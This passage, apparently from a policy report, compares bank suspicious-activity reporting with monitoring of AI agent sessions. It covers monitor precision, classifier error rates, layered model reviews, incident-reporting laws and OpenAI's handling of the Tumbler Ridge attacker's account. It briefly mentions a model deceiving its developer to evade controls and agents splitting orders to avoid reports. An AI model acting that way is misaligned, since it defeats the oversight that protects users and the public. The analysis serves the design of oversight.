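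The median is the rate at the middle bank, which can differ from the rate across all SARs. If two banks file 1,000 SARs each and hear back about 2 and 4 per cent of them, while a third files 100,000 and hears back about 20 per cent, the median is 4 per cent, but investigators followed up almost 20 per cent of all the reports. The institute itself mistook the median for the overall rate in *BPI Survey Finds FinCEN Significantly Underestimates SAR Filing Demands* (2024), which states that only about 4 per cent of the 640,000 SARs led to any follow-up.

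Dividing 640,000 SARs by 16 million alerts also happens to give 4 per cent, but this isn't the share of alerts that became SARs. FinCEN points out that the alerts concerned only money laundering, while the SARs also covered fraud. A sounder figure comes from thirteen banks in the survey, which estimated that, on average, 42 per cent of the alerts they had turned into cases ended in a SAR. Banks therefore discard most of their false alerts before they open a case.

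The survey dates from 2017, and the institute that published it wants regulators to demand less from banks. The institute's newer survey, of fifteen banks, measured how many hours a SAR takes but not how many alerts the banks reviewed or how often investigators responded. The law firm Mayer Brown (2025) was still citing the 2017 results in October 2025. According to Axelsen, Licht and Damsgaard (2025), in *Agentic AI for Financial Crime Compliance*, Danish firms filed over 80,000 reports in 2023 and fewer than half received follow-up. That share could still be several times the American median, but the two countries may not count the same things as follow-up.

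### The claim that 95 per cent of alerts are false

People who sell or advise on monitoring software often say that at least 95 per cent of alerts are false. For example, Thomson Reuters Regulatory Intelligence's *Anti-money laundering controls failing to detect terrorists, cartels, and sanctioned states* (2018) says that banks close over 95 per cent of alerts as false at the first review, and that about 98 per cent of alerts never lead to a SAR. The article, written by a director at a consultancy that advises on these systems, gives no source for either number.

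*End the False Positive Alerts Plague in Anti-Money Laundering (AML) Systems*, a guest post by Furst on a software vendor's blog, attributes another version of the estimate, 90 to 95 per cent, to a report by the accounting firm PwC. This may be the September 2010 PwC paper that Redhead lists among the sources for such estimates. If so, the figure still circulates but describes software from before 2010.

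Redhead's review found published estimates of the false-alarm rate ranging from about 70 to 95 per cent. Most of his interviewees put it at 80 to 90 per cent and said that 2 to 10 per cent of alerts became reports, though two had seen 20 to 30 per cent. In EY's late-2017 survey, the figures varied considerably by type of business.

| What happened to the alerts | Retail banking | Corporate banking | Wealth management | Markets |
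|---|---|---|---|---|
| Led to a SAR | 14% | 6% | 1% | 0.2% |
| Deserved investigation but went no further | 9.1% | 10% | 14% | 6.2% |
| Closed at the first review | 75.7% | 69% | 84.7% | 84.6% |
| Caused by data errors | 1.1% | 15% | 0.3% | 9% |

If every alert that doesn't lead to a SAR counts as false, 86 per cent of alerts are false in retail banking and 99.8 per cent in markets. If the definition covers only data errors and alerts closed at the first review, the figures fall to 77 per cent in retail and 94 per cent in markets, and all four businesses are below 95 per cent. The evidence therefore supports the claim that most alerts lead to no report, but not a general figure of 95 per cent. Almost all of it comes from consultants and people who work in the industry.

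### Why the true error rate is unknown

All these figures measure what staff decided, and the staff may have been wrong. In the standard process that PwC (2019) describes, if a bank considers an alert not suspicious, it treats the alert as a false positive and does no further work on it. But the restaurant's owner may have been mixing drug money with the takings since the restaurant opened, in which case the weekly deposits would look normal to the employee who closed the alert. Such employees also work fast. A former investigator told Redhead that the job was "like drinking from a fire hose" and that managers cared mainly about volume.

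Banks learn more about their mistakes in fraud cases than in laundering cases. Launderers "don't leave a calling card", as one of Redhead's interviewees put it, and laundering has no victim at the bank to report it. In fraud cases, a customer who has lost money usually complains.

A SAR that gets no response is not necessarily a mistake, because an investigator may learn something from it without ever contacting the bank that filed it. The IRS takes part in teams in 94 federal court districts that meet regularly to read SARs and pass leads to the right agency.

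A bank can count its alerts and reports, but not the laundering that never triggered an alert, so it cannot calculate what share of laundering it detects.

Researchers can measure both kinds of error by planting crimes in artificial data. The BIS Innovation Hub, part of an international bank for central banks, did this with the Bank of England in Project Hertha. The Hub's *Identifying financial crime patterns in real-time retail payment systems* describes a year of artificial data covering 1.8 million bank accounts and 308 million transactions. The project team added 2,000 laundering schemes, which made about 1 per cent of the accounts and 0.04 per cent of the transactions criminal. It then tested machine-learning models that flagged the riskiest 1 per cent of accounts.

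When each bank had only its own data, the models found 44 per cent of the criminal accounts. If 1 per cent of the accounts in the test were criminal, as in the training data, then 44 of every 100 flagged accounts were criminal and 56 were innocent. A model for the payment system, which had data on transfers between all the banks but less information on each account, found 39 per cent. When the banks also used the payment system's findings, they caught 12 per cent more criminal accounts, or about 49 per cent of the total. For types of scheme absent from the training data, the improvement was 26 per cent.

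These results look much better than those banks report in practice, but the test was easier in some ways. The planted schemes followed ten patterns that experts already knew, and the test included no business accounts like the restaurant's. The best models also learned from examples labelled as criminal, which banks often lack for the reasons above, and models without labelled examples did far worse.

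### A million false alerts a day

Even a very accurate monitor produces mostly false alerts when harmful activity is rare. Precision, the share of alerts that are correct, depends on three numbers. The base rate *b* is the share of all activity that is harmful. The detection rate *d* is the share of harmful activity that triggers an alert, and the false-positive rate *f* is the share of harmless activity that triggers one.

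precision = (*b* × *d*) / (*b* × *d* + (1 − *b*) × *f*)

Banks often use "false-positive rate" to mean the share of their alerts that are false, rather than the share of innocent customers who are flagged, which is the meaning in the formula. If a monitor flags only 1 per cent of innocent customers, 99 per cent of its alerts may still be false.

Suppose people run 100 million agent sessions a day and 1 in 100,000 is harmful, or 1,000 a day. A monitor that flags 99 per cent of harmful sessions and 1 per cent of harmless ones would raise 990 correct alerts and 999,990 false ones. Its precision would be about 0.1 per cent, so a reviewer would have to check roughly a thousand alerts, on average, to find one harmful session.

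Better detection would barely help, since a monitor that caught every harmful session would add only ten correct alerts. The false-positive rate matters far more:

| False-positive rate | False alerts a day | Correct alerts a day | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 999,990 | 990 | 0.1% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 99,999 | 990 | 1% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 10,000 | 990 | 9% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 1,000 | 990 | 50% |

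About 1 in 100,000 sessions is harmful, so the monitor can wrongly flag only about 1 in 100,000 harmless sessions if half its alerts are to be correct. At a false-positive rate of 1 per cent, a deployer that passed every alert to the authorities would send more reports in three days than the 2.75 million SARs that all American financial firms filed in 2019.

If 1 per cent of harmless sessions trigger an alert and the errors are independent, a person who runs 100 harmless sessions has a 63 per cent chance of triggering at least one alert. A company that runs thousands of sessions would almost certainly trigger some, so a deployer that suspended every customer after one alert would soon lose its heaviest users.

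A deployer can also improve precision by monitoring activity where harm is more common. If 1 in 1,000 sessions with a certain biology tool were harmful, the same monitor would have a precision of 9 per cent instead of 0.1 per cent. This is a practical reason to check high-risk tools more closely than everything else. But nobody knows the true base rate for most uses of agents, and it changes with the definition of harm.

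### Better software for banks

Vendors promise large reductions in false alerts. Sanction Scanner's *AI Powered Transaction Monitoring*, for instance, advertises a cut of 70 to 80 per cent. An 80 per cent cut to the million false alerts above would leave 200,000 and raise precision to only 0.5 per cent. Such a claim also means little unless the vendor reports how detection changed, because software that flags fewer transactions will raise fewer false alerts but may also miss more laundering.

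Project Hertha avoided this problem by making every model flag the same number of accounts, so that a model could have fewer false alerts only by finding more criminals. An earlier test, Project Aurora, compared the usual rules at separate banks with software that analysed networks of transactions. The BIS Innovation Hub reports that the software reduced false positives by up to 80 per cent and detected up to three times as much laundering in complex schemes. Those figures are the best results, and the project concluded that real-world trials were still essential.

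Language models could take over some of the staff's work after an alert. Naik, Dintakurthi and colleagues (2025), in *Co-Investigator AI*, gave case data to models such as GPT-4 and Claude 3 and asked them to draft SARs. The drafts were good in simple cases. In complicated ones the models invented events, even when told not to add anything, and correcting the drafts took up the time saved. The team therefore built a system of specialised agents that detect the type of crime, draft the report and check the draft before a human investigator revises it. The team reports that this system is faster and more accurate, but it was assessing its own work. The failures are also weak evidence about current models, which are far more capable than GPT-4 or Claude 3.

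Axelsen and colleagues built a prototype in which AI agents sort alerts, investigate them and prepare reports for a Danish financial start-up. They tested it on 816,227 sales of game-related digital collectibles. The system's rules produced 3,055,724 alerts, almost four per sale, because each sale has a buyer and a seller and can break several rules at once. In one case, the agents found that two accounts had repeatedly traded back and forth at 60 to 65 dollars, which may have been an attempt to manipulate the market. The trial shows that software can turn many alerts into readable case files. But an alert means only that a rule was triggered, not that a crime was confirmed, so the number of alerts doesn't measure how many sales were criminal.

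Deployers would face a similar excess of alerts if several agents worked on one task and each triggered its own. They should group alerts by task and by principal before anyone reviews them. Banks often fail to group alerts by customer. In EY's survey, 53 per cent of respondents said their systems raised alerts for each account, so a customer with several accounts may produce several alerts.

Machine learning also makes alerts harder to explain. An investigator can see exactly why the sample rule flagged the restaurant, but a model may flag it because its transactions resemble a pattern that nobody has described in words. Pavlidis, Chatzichristofis and Gavriil (2026) argue in *Becoming Suspicious Across Borders* that staff who must review many such alerts may simply defer to the software. Their argument is legal, and they do not measure how often staff defer. The customer can hardly object,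 because laws against "tipping off" suspects limit what the bank may disclose. A deployer not bound by such secrecy rules could tell users why it paused their agent and use their answers to help find its mistakes.

### What a deployer can see

A bank that sees the restaurant deposit 8,400, 9,100 and 8,800 dollars has to guess why, but a deployer can read what the user asked for. For the ten agents that each spent 950 dollars, the instruction might be to buy printer paper for ten departments, or to keep every order under 1,000 dollars so that nobody files a report. The deployer may also have the agent's written reasoning, which can show whether the agent decided on its own to split the order.

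This should allow fewer false alerts than a bank can achieve, but it would intrude more on privacy. Users can also lie to an agent as easily as to a bank. A hacker can claim to be testing a client's security, or split an attack into harmless-looking tasks spread across different deployers. The agent's written reasoning may also leave out what actually led it to act.

Anthropic has published error rates for its filters against requests for help with weapons. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), by Sharma, Tong and colleagues at the company, tested models that screen both a user's requests and the main model's answers. The filters cut the success rate of machine-written attempts to get around the safeguards from 86 to 4.4 per cent, but increased refusals in ordinary use by 0.38 percentage points. A version from January 2026 refused only 0.05 per cent of ordinary traffic. On 100 million sessions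 a day, the first version would cause about 380,000 extra refusals and the later one about 50,000 refusals in total. Even the lower rate is fifty times too high for half the alerts to be correct in the example above. The comparison is only a rough guide, because the filters block answers instead of monitoring what agents do.

Language models can read alerts far more cheaply than people can, which makes repeated checks affordable. Suppose a second model reviews the million alerts in the example with the same accuracy as the first monitor. It would pass on 980 correct alerts and 10,000 false ones. A third would leave 970 correct alerts and 100 false ones, few enough for people to review. About 91 per cent of the remaining alerts would be correct, but the three checks together would miss 30 of the 1,000 harmful sessions.

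This calculation assumes that the three models make unrelated mistakes, which is unlikely. Every model that reviews the session can mistake a security researcher who attacks a company's systems with permission for a criminal. If 1 per cent of the original false alerts were of this kind, about 10,000 would remain however many times they were reviewed. To clear them, the deployer needs information from outside the session, such as proof that the company gave permission.

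Harm from agents is also less clearly defined than money laundering. Laundering takes many forms, and EY listed 25 scenarios that banks look for, but they all relate to a legal offence. Agents might run scams, break into computers, fix prices or buy the wrong goods by mistake. Each harm has its own base rate and needs its own test, so a single accuracy figure for "misuse" could hide the fact that a monitor catches nearly all scams but almost no price-fixing. Careful reviewers will disagree about whether some sessions involved any harm, and in those cases nobody can say whether the alert was false.

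The acceptable rate of false alerts depends on what an alert triggers. If it only asks the user to confirm a purchase, one false alert per hundred sessions may be tolerable. Closing an account or reporting someone to the police requires much stronger evidence. Banks have an incentive to report doubtful cases because they can be punished for missing a crime, and a similar penalty would give deployers the same incentive.

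Deployers can measure some of their errors more easily than banks can. They can stage harmful sessions, as Project Hertha planted criminal accounts, and count how many the monitor catches. This tests only for attacks that the testers thought of. Finding harmful sessions that the monitor missed in real traffic is much harder, because even if it had caught none, a random sample of 10,000 sessions would have only about a 10 per cent chance of containing a harmful one.

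Measuring a low rate of false alerts also takes a large sample. To be 95 per cent confident that a monitor wrongly flags fewer than 1 in 100,000 harmless sessions, a deployer would need to run it on about 300,000 sessions known to be harmless and get no alerts. A deployer with millions of users has enough sessions for this test, but someone has to check that they are harmless.

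## Suspicious activity reports and why banks file too many

After reviewing an alert, a bank's staff must decide whether to send the government a suspicious activity report (SAR). The bank may face a heavy fine if they fail to report a real crime, but it normally loses only staff time if they report an innocent customer. Economists and regulators have long suspected that this imbalance leads banks to file too many reports.

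### What the bank must report and keep secret

eCFR's *Reports by banks of suspicious transactions* requires banks to report suspicious activity of 5,000 dollars or more, including failed attempts and any transaction that is unusual for the customer and that the bank cannot explain. If a restaurant's cash takings suddenly double, the bank may have to file a report unless the owner can show a contract to cater for weddings. The duty also applies when a bank "has reason to suspect" a crime, so an examiner can fault it for signs that its staff missed. Banks may report smaller or more doubtful cases voluntarily.

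The bank must file a SAR within 30 days of first detecting facts that may justify one, or within 60 if it has no suspect yet. In urgent cases, such as ongoing laundering, it must also telephone the authorities immediately. It keeps the supporting documents for five years and must give them to law enforcement agencies on request, without the legal order that investigators need after a section 314(a) match. The customer therefore loses some privacy even if no investigation follows.

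The bank may not tell the customer about the report or disclose anything that would reveal its existence. If someone subpoenas a SAR for a private lawsuit, the bank must refuse to produce it and must inform FinCEN. The law protects the bank and its staff from lawsuits over filing the report and over not telling the customer. An innocent customer will therefore usually not learn of the report, and could hardly sue over it.

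Some banks were unsure how much they could say to customers. FinCEN and four other regulators addressed this in September 2026 in their *Joint Statement on Suspicious Activity Report Confidentiality Considerations Regarding Communications with Customers* (2026). Banks must keep the report secret but may discuss the facts behind it. A bank may ask the restaurant where its cash comes from, discuss the dates and amounts that concern it, and explain that it is closing the account because of suspicious activity. It may do this even if a customer who knows the rules could guess that a SAR exists, as long as it doesn't confirm the guess.

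The statement does not change the law, but Morrison Foerster interprets it as a sign that regulators want banks to be more open with customers. Openness could also make reports more accurate, because asking a customer about the wedding contract may clear up the matter before the bank files a report.

### Two counts of the reports

American firms filed 4.8 million SARs in fiscal year 2025, up from 4.3 million in 2022, according to FinCEN's *Year in Review for FY 2025*. Banks and other deposit-taking institutions filed 2.8 million of them, and money services businesses filed 1.26 million. About 1.25 million reports mentioned structuring.

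*Suspicious Activity Report (SAR) Filings Hit Record in 2025* (2026), by the accounting firm Forvis Mazars, also cites FinCEN data but gives a lower total, 4.1 million for calendar year 2025. It is implausible that the different dates alone explain the gap. The fiscal year ran from October 2024 to September 2025, so the two periods share nine months, and firms would have had to file about 700,000 more reports in the last quarter of 2024 than in the last quarter of 2025. Forvis Mazars' figures imply an average of only about 950,000 reports a quarter in 2024, and filings rose by 8 per cent the next year.

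Most of the gap, about 600,000 reports, comes from banks and credit unions, for which Forvis Mazars counts 2.2 million. FinCEN probably counts their reports differently in the two sets of figures, perhaps because of how it treats corrected or repeated reports, but neither organisation explains the discrepancy. Comparisons between years should use a single series, since switching series could create a false rise or fall of 15 per cent.

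### When it pays to file

A simple rule shows why a bank might report a customer who is almost certainly innocent. Suppose a report costs *c* dollars to prepare, and the bank pays a penalty of *F* dollars if it stays silent about a crime. If *p* is the probability that the transaction is criminal, silence costs the bank *p* × *F* on average. The bank saves money by filing whenever

*p* > *c* / *F*

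If a report costs $50 and the penalty for failing to report a crime is $1 million, the bank files whenever the probability of crime exceeds 1 in 20,000. At that threshold, it would spend $1 million on 20,000 reports to avoid one penalty, and investigators would receive 19,999 reports on innocent transactions for every one on a crime.

This calculation assumes that the government discovers every crime the bank fails to report. If it discovers only 1 in 10, the expected penalty is a tenth as large, and the bank files only when the chance of a crime is at least 1 in 2,000. The calculation also leaves out the harm to everyone else, such as the investigator's lost time and the customer's lost privacy, because the bank does not bear it.

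### Takáts's model of crying wolf

Takáts (2006), in *A Theory of “Crying Wolf”*, developed this idea into a formal model of a bank, a government and one transaction that may be laundering. The bank can pay to monitor the transaction, which gives it an imperfect signal of whether the transaction is criminal. It then decides whether to file a report. The government sees whether the bank filed, but not how strong its suspicion was, and decides how hard to investigate. It fines the bank if it proves laundering that the bank did not report, but never for reporting an innocent customer.

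The bank cannot prove later what it knew at the time. A court reviewing a proven crime cannot recreate the teller's impression that the customer seemed honest. The model therefore bases the fine on the outcome, not on whether the bank's decision was reasonable.

An example with invented numbers shows how the incentives work. Out of 10,000 transactions, 100 are laundering. Monitoring costs 3.60 dollars per transaction and is right 90 per cent of the time, so it marks 90 criminal and 990 innocent transactions as suspicious and misses 10 criminal ones. A report costs 50 dollars. The government uncovers the truth about 0.5 per cent of the transactions that the bank does not report. The bank's average cost per transaction, including expected fines, depends on what it does:

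| Fine for an unreported crime | No monitoring and no reports | Report only suspicious transactions | Report everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20,000 dollars | **1.00** | 9.10 | 53.60 |
| 1 million dollars | 50.00 | **14.00** | 53.60 |
| 20 million dollars | 1,000.00 | 109.00 | **53.60** |

With the smallest fine, the bank's best choice is to ignore laundering. With a fine of $1 million, it monitors transactions and reports selectively, as the government wants. With a fine of $20 million, even the tiny risk that an innocent-looking transaction is laundering is too expensive, so the bank reports all 10,000 transactions. In this example, selective reporting is the bank's best choice only for fines between about $200,000 and $8.9 million.

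The government catches far fewer launderers when the bank reports everything. Suppose it can fully investigate 446 of the 10,000 transactions. If the bank reports selectively, the government can investigate about 401 of the 1,080 reported transactions and 45 of the others, and catch about 33 of the 100 launderers. If the bank reports all 10,000, the government has to choose at random and catches four or five. It would catch just as many if the bank filed no reports, and no money would be spent preparing them.

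Takáts therefore concludes that prosecutions first rise with the fine and then fall back to where they started. A government unsure of the right fine is safer setting it too low than too high. This differs from the usual economic argument for deterring crime with very high penalties, because the penalty falls on an informant, the bank, rather than on the criminal.

The model also implies, counterintuitively, that fines should fall when laundering becomes more harmful. The government will then investigate more, so a bank that misses something is more likely to be caught, and a smaller fine gives it the same incentive. Takáts argues that raising fines after the attacks of September 2001 was understandable but may have been a mistake.

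### Three remedies

Takáts's first remedy is to lower the fines. His second is a "safe harbour", under which regulators promise not to fine banks with a good reporting record for a certain period. His third is to charge banks a fee for each report, so that they consider whether the report is worth an investigator's attention. In the example above, a fee of 65 dollars would make selective reporting the cheapest choice even with the 20 million dollar fine. The government could return the money to the banking industry as a whole, since the fee is meant to change behaviour, not raise revenue.

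A fee would charge a bank even for a useful report on a real criminal, and it might burden a small bank more than a large one. But in the model, a fee may be necessary when reports are very cheap to produce. If software reduced the cost of a report in the example to less than about 45 cents, no fine would work, because any fine large enough to make the bank pay for monitoring would also make it report everything. AI systems that draft SARs, like those that Naik and colleagues tested, could therefore save banks money but make the reports as a whole less useful.

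The model simplifies how regulators behave. FinCEN usually penalises a bank for a poor monitoring programme rather than a single missed report. Takáts acknowledges this but argues that regulators judge a programme by whether it caught what later turned out to be suspicious. The model also treats all reports as alike, whereas a real SAR includes a written account from which an investigator can judge how worried the bank is.

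### Does the evidence fit?

Takáts found that American data from around 2000 fitted the model. FinCEN's fines for failing to file SARs rose from $100,000 in 2002 to $35 million in 2004. Banks' annual filings grew by about 20,000 a year from 1997 to 2000 and by about 45,000 a year from 2001 to 2004. Federal laundering prosecutions peaked in 1999 and then declined, although estimates of the amount laundered stayed roughly stable. In 2005 FinCEN warned that banks were filing reports whether or not they suspected anything, to avoid trouble with regulators.

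These trends are weak evidence of causation. The prosecution figures include only cases in which laundering was the most serious offence, so they leave out drug traffickers who were found through a SAR but charged mainly with trafficking. Prosecutors may also have changed their priorities after September 2001. FinCEN's warning is more direct evidence, but it gives the agency's impression rather than a measure of how many filings were defensive.

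*Are Bankers "Crying Wolf"?* (dalla Pellegrina, Di Maio and colleagues, 2022) studied reports filed in Italy from 2009 to 2012, after the country told banks to rely more on their own judgement of risk and less on fixed criteria. The change was supposed to reduce useless reports, but the study concludes that false positives probably increased. It also concludes that banks missed fewer crimes, although this is based on a model's predictions, not a count of missed crimes. The paper also cites earlier work that found less over-reporting and better reports in the Netherlands after a similar change, but more over-reporting in the United States.

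*The impact of anti-money laundering oversight on banks' suspicious transaction reporting* (Gara, Manaresi and colleagues, 2019) tested the effect of regulators' pressure more directly by comparing Italian banks' reports before and after inspections. It used banks that had not just been inspected to account for general trends. Inspections led banks to file more reports, especially when the authorities then took action against the bank. Banks filed more high-quality reports as well as more poor ones, so the authorities gained information without a fall in average quality. The same researchers studied the question again in *Anti-money-laundering oversight and banks’ reporting of suspicious transactions* (2024), using data on inspections, enforcement, and the quantity and quality of reports.

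This contradicts the claim that more pressure always makes reports worse, but not Takáts's model, in which pressure helps until fines become excessive. Italian banks in these years may not have faced enough pressure to start reporting everything. An inspector may also show a bank how to monitor better, while a larger fine only increases the penalty for a mistake.

It is unclear whether American banks have passed that point. FinCEN imposed over $1.3 billion in penalties in fiscal 2025, far more than in 2004, and SARs are still increasing. But fraud may have increased too, in which case banks should be filing more reports. To measure defensive filing, researchers would need to know how suspicious the bank thought each customer was when it filed.

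### Marijuana businesses and reports without further suspicion

The law requires banks to file some reports from which investigators learn little. By 2014 several states had legalised the sale of marijuana, but it remained a federal crime. A licensed shop's takings were therefore proceeds of crime under federal law, and a bank that accepted them had to file a SAR even if the shop obeyed every state rule.

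In February 2014, FinCEN issued guidance that created three kinds of suspicious activity report for banks serving marijuana businesses. A bank filed a "limited" report if it had found nothing suspicious apart from the marijuana business itself. It filed a "priority" report if the customer might be breaking state law or conflicting with a federal enforcement priority, such as keeping marijuana away from children. It filed a "termination" report if it was closing the account to maintain an effective anti-money-laundering programme.

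The bank therefore had to report a shop it considered honest, and keep reporting it as long as it remained a customer. On FinCEN's usual cycle of one report every 90 days, a bank with a thousand such shops would file about 4,000 reports a year, even if it had no new suspicions about them. Lower fines would not prevent these reports, because the reporting trigger requires them even when the bank has no fear of making a mistake.

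The labels reduce the damage because they let an investigator looking at marijuana businesses set aside the "limited" reports and read the "priority" ones. Investigators in Takáts's model can't do this because they cannot distinguish a strong suspicion from a weak one. A regulator that must require many routine reports can at least make them easy to separate from the worrying ones.

### FinCEN's guidance of October 2025

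In *Frequently Asked Questions Regarding Suspicious Activity Reporting Requirements* (2025), FinCEN and the banking regulators tried to discourage some unnecessary work. Deposits close to 10,000 dollars do not require a SAR unless the bank knows, suspects or has reason to suspect that the customer wants to avoid a currency transaction report. The size of the restaurant's three deposits, each between 8,000 and 10,000 dollars, would therefore not be enough to require a report.

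In 2000 FinCEN suggested that banks report continuing suspicious activity at least every 90 days, and over time people misread this as a duty to review the customer again after every SAR. FinCEN also states in the guidance that no separate review is necessary if the bank's ordinary monitoring is good enough. Banks that keep the old cycle can file the first report on day 30, review the 90 days that follow, and file again by day 150.

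Finally, a bank need not document a decision not to file, which gives staff a reason to file less. If a report took two hours and staff had to spend nearly as long justifying in writing each decision not to report, they would save little time by not filing and would expose the bank to a fine.

In announcing the answers, FinCEN (2025) said the Treasury wanted to "de-prioritize low-value activity". But the answers do not change the law, and a bank with no record of why it chose not to file a report may struggle to defend that choice if the customer turns out to be a criminal. Cautious banks may therefore keep writing these records. The regulators' proposal to concentrate enforcement on "significant or systemic" failures could do more, because it would reduce the expected penalty for a single missed report. The figures for fiscal 2025 cannot show whether the guidance worked, since that year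 ended nine days before FinCEN published it.

### AI laws that require reports of incidents

Several laws require AI developers to report incidents to governments, but not suspicious customers. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires developers of the most advanced models to report a "critical safety incident" within 15 days, or within 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, sets a 72-hour limit. The EU AI Act requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents without undue delay.

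| Rule | What triggers a report | Time limit |
|---|---|---|
| Bank's SAR duty | Suspicion, or reason for suspicion, about transactions of at least 5,000 dollars | 30 days, or up to 60 without a suspect |
| California's SB 53 | Critical safety incident | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent danger |
| New York's RAISE Act | Critical safety incident | 72 hours |
| EU AI Act, for the most capable general-purpose models | Serious incident | Without undue delay |

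An incident is usually easier to recognise than a suspicion. For example, SB 53 covers cases where loss of control of a model causes death or injury. It also covers a model deceiving its developer to get around controls, if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. The second case requires judgement, but the developer is still reporting something its model did rather than what a customer may be planning.

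Takáts assumes that a bank reports honestly on somebody else's crime, but a developer that reports an incident may be admitting its own failure, which could lead to bad publicity, lawsuits or an order to change its product. The developer is more likely to report too little than too much, so a substantial penalty for hiding an incident makes sense. The same penalty for failing to report a suspicious user could lead developers to file too many reports.

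### The account that OpenAI did not report

On 10 February 2026, an 18-year-old in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, killed two family members at home and then five children and a teacher at a school, DW reported. OpenAI had banned the attacker's ChatGPT account eight months earlier. Although the case involved a chatbot and not an agent, OpenAI faced the same decision as a bank with a suspicious customer, but no law specified when it had to report.

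OpenAI's automated system flagged the account, and staff reviewed it. TechCrunch's *OpenAI debated calling police about suspected Canadian shooter’s chats* (2026) reports that the conversations described gun violence and that employees debated whether to contact the Canadian police. *Before Tumbler Ridge, Reporting Suggests OpenAI Made a Choice*, by Edelson, a law firm campaigning over the case, says that about a dozen employees were involved and that the company's leaders decided against contacting the police. OpenAI's policy required an "imminent and credible risk of serious physical harm to others".

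In a letter explaining the decision to the Canadian government, Ann O'Leary, OpenAI's vice president of global policy, wrote that staff had not found credible and imminent planning in June 2025 (O'Leary, 2026). OpenAI had since relaxed its criteria, so that a user no longer had to discuss the target, means and timing of an attack before staff could refer the case. It would have reported the account under the new criteria. It also promised the Canadian police a direct contact and said it would regularly review the thresholds in its automated systems.

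According to the letter, the attacker had used a second account, which OpenAI found only after the police released the attacker's name. A ban without a report can therefore leave everyone worse informed, because the company loses track of the user. When a bank closes an account and files a SAR, investigators who later come across the same person can at least consult the report.

One terrible case does not show where the threshold should be without data on how many similar accounts OpenAI reviewed and how many of those users went on to hurt someone. No one can know whether a police visit in June 2025 would have prevented the attack. False reports also do more harm here than in banking, because unannounced police visits can distress young people, as OpenAI has pointed out, while most customers named in a SAR never hear about it.

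### Canada's response

The Government of Canada's *Bill C-34, the Safe Social Media Act* summarises the online safety bill that the government introduced on 10 June 2026. The text published by the Parliament of Canada would require a chatbot to interrupt the conversation if a user expresses an intention to kill or seriously injure someone, and then direct the user to a crisis service with human staff.

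The bill's chatbot provisions do not require companies to tell the police, though later regulations could add measures for such situations. A company would have to disclose to a new regulator its criteria for contacting the police, "if any", as well as how many times it contacted them, which agencies and in what circumstances. The public version would leave out the circumstances. The regulator could issue guidance on when to contact the police, according to GALA's *New digital safety regime raises the bar for social media platforms*.

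DLA Piper (2026) puts the proposed administrative penalties at up to 10 million dollars or 3 per cent of global revenue, whichever is greater, with higher criminal fines for the most serious offences. A company with global revenue of 20 billion dollars could face an administrative penalty of up to 600 million dollars.

Luke Neilson works for the Justice Centre for Constitutional Freedoms, a Canadian advocacy group that opposes Bill C-34. In the Epoch Times article *Bill C-34’s AI provisions put privacy and access to information at risk*, he argues that the bill's large penalties and vague duties would encourage companies to report defensively and send false positives to the police. He also suggests that a "crisis intervention service" could include the police.

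The incentive exists but is weaker than under the SAR rule, because the penalties would apply to a company that failed to interrupt a dangerous conversation or disclose its criteria, not directly to one that decided against calling the police. The crisis provision also directs the user to a service but does not require the company to send the conversation there. Public anger may be a stronger pressure, since no company wants to explain after an attack why it did not alert the police. Takáts counts reputational damage among the sanctions that can lead banks to over-report, and a chatbot company can suffer it without any change in the law.

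The disclosures would help only partly. They would show how often companies contacted the police, but the bill does not expressly require companies to count the cases staff reviewed and did not refer, or to find out what happened after a referral. A rise from 100 to 1,000 notifications could mean a company had become better at finding dangerous users or merely more afraid of missing one.

British Columbia's attorney general, Niki Sharma, welcomed the online safety bill but thought it fell short of what the province wanted (The Canadian Press, *B.C. welcomes online safety bill, despite shortfalls, AG Niki Sharma says*, 2026). After media reports in September suggested that ChatGPT had coached the Tumbler Ridge attacker, Sharma asked the federal government to change the Criminal Code to ensure accountability for AI (The Canadian Press, *B.C. attorney general seeks Criminal Code change after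 Tumbler Ridge AI chat*, 2026). Prime Minister Mark Carney promised that Parliament would address AI safety that autumn, but it was unclear whether he meant Bill C-34 or a separate law (Karadeglija, *Parliament to address AI safety, Carney says after Tumbler Ridge ChatGPT reports*, 2026).

### A reporting rule that deployers would not abuse

A rule for agents should separate a deployer's own failures from its suspicions about users. If an agent ignores a command to stop and causes damage, the deployer should have to report the incident or face a serious penalty for hiding it. If the deployer merely suspects that a user is planning a crime, the banking evidence supports a narrower duty and a smaller penalty. The rest of this proposal is an inference from that evidence, since no government has tested such a rule on agents.

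Deployers should have to report a short list of specific events, and only after a person has reviewed the evidence. The list might include an agent's attempt to buy a dangerous pathogen without authorisation, or a user's instruction to break into a hospital's computers. "Suspicious agent activity" would be too broad, because almost any unusual session could qualify. Deployers could report other worrying cases voluntarily, as banks can. They should report imminent threats to life immediately by telephone, rather than in a report due within 30 days.

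In each report, the deployer should also state how confident it is and attach the main evidence. This would give investigators the information the government lacks in Takáts's model. If a deployer sent 500 reports in a month but marked only ten as strong, an official could read those ten first. The regulator could check a sample to see whether the reports marked strong were better than the others.

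A regulator should penalise deployers for failing to monitor or for repeatedly ignoring clear evidence, but not for one reasonable decision that turned out badly. This distinction is easier to draw with agents than with banks. A bank may be unable to prove what a teller noticed, but a deployer can store the flagged session and the reviewer's notes, so the regulator can judge the decision on what the reviewer knew. The notes should be short, or staff may find it easier to report a user than to explain why they didn't.

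The regulator also needs a way to discourage useless reports, because software can write them for almost nothing. It could charge a small fee for reports above a certain number, or publish the share of each deployer's reports that investigators found useful. A strict cap would be worse, because a deployer that discovered a large criminal operation late in the month might have no reports left.

American law protects a bank that files a suspicious activity report but not one that examines a case carefully and decides not to file. A similar rule for AI agents would make reporting the safe choice whenever a deployer's staff were unsure. A fairer rule would protect deployers from liability for either decision if they had reasonable grounds. It should not protect a deployer that knowingly makes a false report or sends users' conversations to the police without reviewing them.

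Even if reports on users had to stay secret, FinCEN's distinction between a report and the facts behind it would let deployers explain why they had paused an agent. A deployer could tell a security researcher that it had paused the researcher's agent for scanning a hospital's network, and ask for proof that the hospital had agreed to the scan, without revealing whether it had contacted the police. If the researcher produced the hospital's written permission within the hour, the deployer could restart the agent and might not need to file a report.

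## What investigators get from the reports

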